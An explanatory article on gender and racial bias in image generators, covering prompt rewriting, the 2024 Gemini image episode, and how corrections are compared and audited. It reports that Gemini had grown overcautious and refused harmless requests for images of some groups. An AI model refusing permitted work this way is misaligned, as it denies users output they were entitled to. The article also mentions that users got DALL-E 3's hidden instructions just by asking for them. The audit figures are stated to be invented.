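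| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI warns that these scores are meaningful only relative to each other. To keep the product fast and simple, OpenAI launched with only the tuned instructions, which scored 64.0, even though a second rewrite helped much more than tuning did.

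Users could extract those instructions just by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes a rule that images of professions should specify gender and race "in an unbiased way". Different accounts received the same text, which suggests that ChatGPT had not made it up. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben described a December 2023 version of the instructions that assigned ancestries with "EQUAL probability", and reported that the rule was gone a month later.

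Its removal might help explain why DALL·E 3 did so badly in the 2025 tests, even though ChatGPT still passed the prompts to the model. For neutral prompts about one person, OpenAI classed 90% of the people in DALL·E 3's images as white and 0% as Black, compared with 67% and 19% for 4o image generation. OpenAI did not publish the rewriting instructions used in the test, so this explanation is uncertain.

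OpenAI also made 20 images for each neutral prompt and checked whether race and gender varied among them. With the newer system, 85% of prompts produced more than one racial group, up from 52%, but only 46% produced both men and women. To improve this, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change the model instead of the prompt. It wanted the defaults to eventually suit each user's location.

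Prompt rewriting continues in 2026. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* says that the main language model automatically revises prompts "for improved performance". In its example, a request for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf" becomes a description in which the otter wears the scarf and both animals are "cute and friendly". The guide does not mention demographic variation. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports tests for sexual, violent and hateful images. Neither that card nor the one for version 2.0 reports shares by gender or race like those of 2025.

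### The Gemini episode of February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within about three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and anger over apparent refusals to draw white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

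The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for prompts "that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said a prompt for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate response, and that Google had never meant Gemini to refuse to create images of any group.

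Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both, so the episode is not clear evidence against prompt rewriting. It does show that any rule for varying the people in images can fail without a working test for context. Google gave no figures for how often either failure occurred, and the pictures that spread online were probably among the worst.

Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith but imperfect attempt at variety. Google's explanation fits the second view better, but a company's account of its own mistake isn't enough to establish its motive.

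Google began to bring back images of people in August 2024, at first for paying users and with the newer Imagen 3. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for a later system, lists "historically accurate scenes" among the intended uses. Google DeepMind also reports on its product page that it evaluates representation, but neither the page nor the model card gives results or describes a rule for varying people. In Balestri's audit of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, neutral prompts produced mostly images of white women, so if Google still had such a rule in 2025, it had little effect on those prompts.

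### When the model ignores the added word

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, measured how well prompt expansion works. They added a gender, race or age to occupation prompts, made 250 images for each with DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1, and labelled them automatically. DALL·E 2 drew the wrong gender about 5% of the time for several jobs that it associated with the other gender. Stable Diffusion did much worse. The last column below shows the share of women that would result if a rewriter used "female" and "male" equally often and the opposite wording always worked:

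| Prompt to Stable Diffusion | Images of the other gender | Women after an even split of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "a female police officer" | 24% | 38% |
| "a female roofer" | 19% | 41% |
| "a male housekeeper" | 25% | 63% |
| "a male receptionist" | 53% | 77% |
| "a male administrative assistant" | 60% | 80% |

An operator could correct the gender ratio in images of police officers by asking for women about two-thirds of the time. The same method would not work for administrative assistants, because 60% of the images would still show women even if every prompt said "male". The labelling program may cause some of these errors, but they are probably too large for it to be the main cause.

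Newer models follow gender words better, but Jin and colleagues found in their TikTok study that these models often get a requested skin tone wrong. A rewriter may therefore balance gender well but have much less effect on skin tone. Naik and Nushi had already found that DALL·E 2 did not always follow racial words, with at least 9% of the images for "black mail carrier" showing white people.

### What else arrives with the word

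An added word can change more than the attribute it names. When Naik and Nushi asked DALL·E 2 for "a female announcer", most of the women appeared East Asian, so correcting a gender skew created an ethnic one. They avoided adjectives such as "Ethiopian" for everyday scenes because these filled the pictures with flags. They wrote "an office in Ethiopia" instead, but DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion both drew poorer-looking offices than an image search returned. They also cite a study in which clothing, such as shirts and dresses, differed less between prompts for men and for women in DALL·E 2 than in Stable Diffusion.

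OpenAI found similar effects in DALL·E 3. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. In a concert scene, describing a male guitarist as Asian made the female violinist beside him look Asian too, though describing him as African did not affect her in the same way. When prompts asked for blind or deaf people, the images often showed their eyes or ears covered. A rewriter that added disability to more prompts would therefore spread this stereotype unless it also described the person's appearance.

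Images that go against a stereotype can also be less realistic or less varied. Naik and Nushi measured how closely sets of generated images resembled sets of results from Bing's image search. For DALL·E 2, images of male CEOs and roofers were closer to the search results than images of female ones, while the opposite held for nurses and childcare workers. A set can score badly because its images lack variety or because they are poorly drawn, so individual pictures of female roofers may not look worse. But a product that rewrites prompts to balance gender could give users a narrower range of images for the gender it adds.

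The rewriter sometimes misinterprets the request. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about tiny potato kings. Even rewriting that has nothing to do with demographics can hinder users who know exactly what they want. Popular AI describes a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task. A later version of the study found that rewriting helped with some tasks and harmed others.

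### Who should control the rewriting

Some users object to any change they did not ask for. A storyboard artist, for example, needs the same character in every frame. Popular AI cites a user whose characters changed ethnicity between images, and a 2025 complaint that Adobe Firefly mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. A developer who wanted to leave ethnicity unspecified asked for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewriter gave each child a different ethnicity.

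The objection is strongest when the user has already described the people or needs them to stay the same. It is weaker when the prompt leaves their appearance open. A realistic picture of children, for example, has to show some skin tone, and the image model determines it if the rewritten prompt doesn't specify one.

The main argument for varying demographics by default is that most people who ask for "a doctor" give no demographic details, so without a rule they would keep getting images of the same kind of doctor. The drawback is that the provider's chosen mix may not suit any particular user. OpenAI concedes that its choices may not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

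Other users mainly want to know about the rewriting and be able to control it. In the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, one developer who had discovered the practice by accident wanted OpenAI to disclose it, so that customers could decide whether to use another model. Someone replied that customers could already judge the images and leave if they didn't like them. But a customer who sees only a few images can't easily tell that a rewriting rule influenced them.

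Providers have disclosed prompt rewriting more than they have let people control it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its cloud service rewrote every DALL·E 3 prompt, partly to make the images more diverse. Until the model was retired in March 2026, developers could read the new prompt but could not turn the rewriting off. OpenAI's current tool also returns the revised text to developers. OpenAI suggests that users adjust ChatGPT's personalisation settings or state the attributes they want, but this helps only those who know that the default needs correcting.

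Letting users turn off prompt rewriting would address most of the objections from artists and developers, and it would let auditors test the image model without the rewriter. The choice of default would still matter, because many users would never change the setting. A sensible design would vary people's appearance only when the prompt and the conversation leave it open, show the rewritten prompt, and let users turn the variation off.

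Developers who can read the revised prompts can also use them to find where a skew arises. Suppose a developer requests "a doctor" 100 times, and 50 of the revised prompts specify a woman but only 38 images show one. The rewriter has split the prompts evenly, and the image model is not following them. If only 15 revised prompts specify a woman and the rest specify a man, the developer should change the rewriting instructions before retraining any model.

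## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

Suppose a developer wants half of the doctors in its product's pictures to be women and accepts anything from 40% to 60%. The product passes with 48%. To find out what produced that result, the developer measures the share of women at six points, using the same neutral prompts and 1,000 images for each version of the system. The figures are invented.

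| Where the developer measures | Women | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Training images captioned "doctor" | 40% | 10 points below an equal share |
| Those whose captions leave gender out | 32% | −8 |
| Base model at low guidance | 30% | −2 |
| After preference tuning, at low guidance | 24% | −6 |
| Tuned model at the product's guidance scale | 12% | −12 |
| With prompt rewriting | 48% | +36 |

Women make up 40% of the doctors in the photographs, 10 points short of an equal share. Among photographs whose captions leave gender out, their share falls to 32%, because captions name the gender of female doctors more often. Both shortfalls are dataset bias, but they need different corrections. New captions could bring the 32% back towards 40%, but reaching 50% would take more pictures of female doctors or more weight on the existing ones.

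The base model's 30% is close to the 32% for comparable captions. With 1,000 images, chance can produce a 2-point gap, so the audit gives no evidence that the text encoder and the network add skew overall. One of them could still lower the share while the other raises it. A developer who compared the 30% with the 40% would have attributed 10 points of amplification to the model and might have replaced a text encoder that did little harm.

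The share fell from 30% to 24% when only the preference tuning changed, so those 6 points are training bias. Raising the guidance scale to the product's value then cuts the share from 24% to 12% without changing any weights.

Prompt rewriting hides these losses but doesn't repair them. Suppose the rewriter adds a gender to 95% of prompts, half of them "female", and the model always generates the specified gender. If 12% of the model's images show women when no gender is specified, the product's overall share is 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 12% = 48.1%. Doubling the model's 12% to 24% would raise the overall share only to 48.7%. An audit of the finished product would barely detect the improvement, but anyone using the model without the rewriter would see twice as many women.

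### Why the order of testing matters

The 6 points for tuning and 12 for guidance depend on the order in which the developer tested them. Suppose the base model draws 22% women at the product's guidance scale. If the developer raises the guidance first, the share falls by 8 points, from 30% to 22%, and tuning then lowers it by another 10. The total is 18 points either way, but guidance looks twice as harmful as tuning when tuning is tested first, and less harmful than tuning when guidance is tested first.

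For choosing a repair, the effect each one would have on the current model is more useful than the average over the two orders, which assigns 8 points to tuning and 10 to guidance. Undoing the tuning would raise the share from 12% to 22%, lowering the guidance scale would raise it to 24%, and doing both would raise it to 30%. Almost all of the remaining 20-point gap was already in the images and captions.

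An early repair can also make a later one unnecessary. Under the simplified guidance formula, if a model draws men and women equally often both for "doctor" and without a prompt, it stays balanced at every guidance scale, so guidance needs no separate correction. The developer should therefore repeat the audit after each repair.

### Matching the correction to the stage

| Correction | Access needed | Cost | What it can repair | What it leaves in place |
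|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing or adding images | Training data and the ability to retrain | Very high for large models | Unequal numbers of images | Skew from ready-made parts, tuning and settings |
| Rewriting captions | Training data and the ability to retrain | Very high for large models | Mismatch between captions and prompts | Who appears in the images |
| Correcting the text encoder or its output | Model weights | Low to moderate | Associations in the encoded prompt | Associations in the denoising network |
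| Editing cross-attention | Model weights | Low, with no training run | Skew for listed words | Skew for other words |
| Fine-tuning towards target shares | Model weights and a classifier | Moderate to high | Total skew at the tested settings | Attributes outside the target |
| Correcting the reward model | The tuning process | A new tuning run | Skew from preference tuning | Skew from earlier stages |
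| Changing the guidance | Generation settings | Little or none | Skew that guidance adds | Skew at low guidance |
| Steering each image | Weights and generation code | Up to 12 times the time per image | Total skew for chosen prompts | The model's own defaults |
| Rewriting prompts | The prompt | One language-model call | Shares for prompts it recognises as neutral | Skew for anyone who bypasses it |

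Smith and colleagues describe a trade-off between corrections that take little computing and work without access to the model, and corrections that treat causes but take a "prohibitive" amount of computing. They put embedding corrections in the second group, which is too pessimistic because some, such as Chuang and colleagues' projection, need no training. Retraining on better data does belong in that group.

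In the worked audit, the developer could start by lowering the guidance scale, which takes almost no effort but may make pictures match their prompts less closely. The developer would then repeat the preference tuning with a corrected reward model. In the meantime, the rewriter could keep the product within its target.

### What to check after a correction

Smith and colleagues want researchers to test every correction for five things: bias reduction against a defined target, image fidelity, prompt adherence, generalisation to unseen concepts, and negative side effects. They found no standard benchmark that covers all five. Researchers often choose their own measures, which can hide damage that those measures miss, and the code for some important methods is unavailable.

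The check on the target attribute should use the same settings before and after the correction, with starting noise that played no part in tuning. Other attributes need the same check, because changing one can disturb another. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, found that SDXL-Turbo drew women for 50.9% of "tennis player" images. When they added an ethnic group to the prompt, the share changed:

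| Group added to "tennis player" | Women |
|---|---|
| White | 56.3% |
| Black | 40.0% |
| East Asian | 35.3% |
| South Asian | 21.9% |

A rewriter that used these four groups equally often would balance ethnicity but cut the share of women to about 38%. It would also produce few images of South Asian women, and separate totals for gender and ethnicity would not show this.

Gender totals across a set of pictures can also be balanced even when individual pictures show teams of only men or only women. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) found that their earlier gender and race vectors made the people within each picture more alike than the uncorrected model did. Their new method locates each person partway through denoising and applies a separate vector to each. In FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion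 3.5 Large, this produced more varied groups while keeping image quality close to the original.

#### Prompts that state an attribute

A corrected model still has to draw a man or a woman on request. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one that states a stereotypical attribute and one that states the opposite. Qwen-Image followed 72% of the stereotypical requests and 48% of the opposite ones. For example, it drew a man every time for "a woman mover helping with relocation". In scenes where all three of its neutral images had shown the stereotype, it followed 97% of the stereotypical requests and 54% of the opposite ones.

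These rates overstate the problem for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image's neutral images leaned towards the stereotype. But Stable Diffusion 3, which they had not used to choose the scenes, showed the same pattern. Developers should run such requests before and after a correction, since the uncorrected model may already fail many of them. They should also test prompts whose context determines an attribute, such as "the founding fathers".

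Refusals can also distort the comparison. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of the neutral prompts, mostly those about race, religion and professions. A correction that makes a model refuse more often could lower its measured skew without changing how it depicts people.

#### Unrelated prompts and image quality

After a correction, prompts about landscapes or furniture should give nearly the same pictures as before. *FairFlow* (2026) compares pictures from two models before and after its correction, using everyday captions unrelated to stereotypes, and finds the scenes largely preserved. A few examples can reveal obvious damage but will probably miss a fault that affects one picture in fifty. In a larger test, evaluators could generate thousands of before-and-after pairs, using the same starting noise for both pictures in a pair, and inspect the pairs that differ most.

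For prompts about people, similarity to the original picture is a poor measure of success, because a correction that does nothing gets a perfect score. In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Gandikota and colleagues' cross-attention edit had the highest similarity score of the gender corrections but did not reduce the gender skew.

Another common score, FID, measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Kim and colleagues, who developed TES, used faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, as the real images. A corrected generator can therefore score better because its faces are more varied, even if they look no more realistic. Comparing human ratings of individual pictures separately for each group would avoid this problem.

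#### New occupations and new scenes

A correction tuned on "a photo of a doctor" may fail for "a radiographer" or for a doctor in a park. LightFair's improvement was much smaller on prompts taken from real captions than on its fixed template. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated settings, generating 66,240 images with four uncorrected models. Gender cues, typical clothes and tools mostly persisted even in unrelated settings. In SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, every dancer was labelled female in all settings.

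Kolli and colleagues did not test corrections, so their results can't show which ones remain effective when the scene changes. But the results do mean a developer can't expect changing the scene to remove the stereotype. The test set should therefore include occupations that weren't used in tuning and scenes outside work.

### Equal shares with worse portrayal

Suppose the product in the worked audit draws 52 male and 48 female doctors. Of these, 39 men and 12 women are treating patients, and the others are posing for the camera. The overall gender split passes the developer's test, but women make up only 24% of the doctors shown treating patients.

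Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, found a real pattern of this kind. They generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, changing only "man" to "woman" in prompts for people at work. A vision-language model described each person's activity, gaze, posture and clothing under instructions not to mention gender. The team then calculated how much of each difference came from the job:

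role-specific gap = gap for the occupation − gap with no occupation

Four generators tended to show men working and women posing. The difference in posture appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was larger for jobs that few women hold. The models also drew women younger in better-paid jobs. Each person's gender was visible in the images that the vision-language model described, so its descriptions may contain stereotypes of their own. To reduce that risk, the team also used separate programs to measure posture and detect objects in people's hands.

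Fair Diffusion, which can steer towards any description a user supplies, did not solve the problem in the examples the team shows. Their own correction makes the layout less dependent on gender. For the first *K* steps of generation, it averages the network's predictions for both genders, then switches to the requested prompt:

prediction = ½ · prediction("man") + ½ · prediction("woman") for the first *K* steps

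This removed 79% to 97% of the measured gap in activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects, while at least 95% of the images showed the requested gender. It took about a fifth more computation. Starting with one gender and switching to the other worked less well, with as few as half the images showing the requested gender. The 79% to 97% range doesn't cover facial expression or clothing, which need a separate check.

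A correction can also make the treatment of groups more equal by making all the images more alike. When Choi and colleagues added instructions against stereotypes to prompts for objects, the differences between groups shrank, but so did the variety within each group. FLUX.2 Pro improved on both measures, whereas GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image defaulted to new fixed designs.

### How the corrections compare

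The largest set of comparable results covers Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 images for each of six professions. *LightFair* reports most of the figures, and Kim and colleagues add TES. The quality gap is the difference between groups in how well the pictures match their prompts. Lower is better in every column:

| Correction | Gender skew | Quality gap by gender | Racial skew | Quality gap by race |
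|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 1.90 | 0.54 | 1.60 |
| EntiGen (instruction in the prompt) | 0.46 | 2.63 | 0.37 | 2.88 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Cross-attention edit | 0.78 | 1.79 | 0.44 | 1.40 |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 2.31 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| LightFair | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| TES | 0.09 | 1.88 | 0.14 | 1.03 |

TES came closest to equal shares but hardly changed the quality gap between men and women. LightFair nearly halved that gap and adds almost nothing to the time per image, so it may be the better choice for a service with heavy traffic. EntiGen reduced the racial skew but widened the quality gap between racial groups. Many of the smaller differences in quality are unreliable. For example, the unchanged model's gender gap is 1.90 ± 0.67.

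These tests come from the papers that introduced LightFair and TES, so they may favour those methods. Both papers report identical figures for the older corrections, including the error ranges, so the TES paper is probably not an independent second test of them.

Luo and colleagues, who tested only corrections developed by others, got a different result for Fair Diffusion. They compared the mix of people in the images with US labour statistics and world population figures, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 86.6 without correction, 89.2 with Fair Diffusion, 92.3 with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, and 93.4 with PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt. The scale makes these differences look small, because even a model that generated only men would score 85.4 when measured against an equal gender split.

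Because the two comparisons use different prompts and references, Fair Diffusion could move images closer to labour statistics without moving them closer to equal shares. Luo and colleagues' score also combines gender, race and age, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

Dai and colleagues compared rewriting with embedding steering on Qwen-Image. A vision-language model rated each picture's stereotyping *b* from 0 to 5 and judged whether it still showed the requested scene (*Y* = 1) or not (*Y* = 0). The combined score is

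*S* = 100 · average of *Y* · (1 − *b*/5)

so a picture that loses the scene earns nothing, however free of stereotypes it is.

| Correction on Qwen-Image | Stereotyping | Pictures that keep the scene | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting without further information | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting, given the stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering between the two explicit prompts | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |
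| Steering between scenes written by a language model | 1.01 | 23.2% | 14.8 |

The method with the lowest stereotyping failed to preserve the requested scene in more than three-quarters of its pictures. Rewriting and the best steering method had similar combined scores, but rewriting preserved the scene more often. Both had to be given the stereotype that the prompt would trigger. When the program had to use a stereotype recorded for a different prompt, no method did better than the unchanged model.

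Even the gains with full information are uncertain, because the same vision-language model wrote the new prompts and scored the pictures. When a different model scored a sample of the pictures, stereotyping still fell, but no method significantly improved the combined score.

### Checking again after an update

Switching to a newer model does not reliably reduce bias. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations and finds that SDXL had a stronger gender skew than the older version 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, although the differences were small. Faster versions of a model also need their own audit. On Luo and colleagues' scale, SDXL scored 89.3, while three versions trained to imitate it in fewer steps scored 85.8 to 87.8.

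A developer who keeps the test prompts, settings and labelling tools fixed can repeat the whole audit after each update. Some prompts should never be used for tuning, because a developer who keeps adjusting a correction until it passes the same test may improve results little on other prompts.
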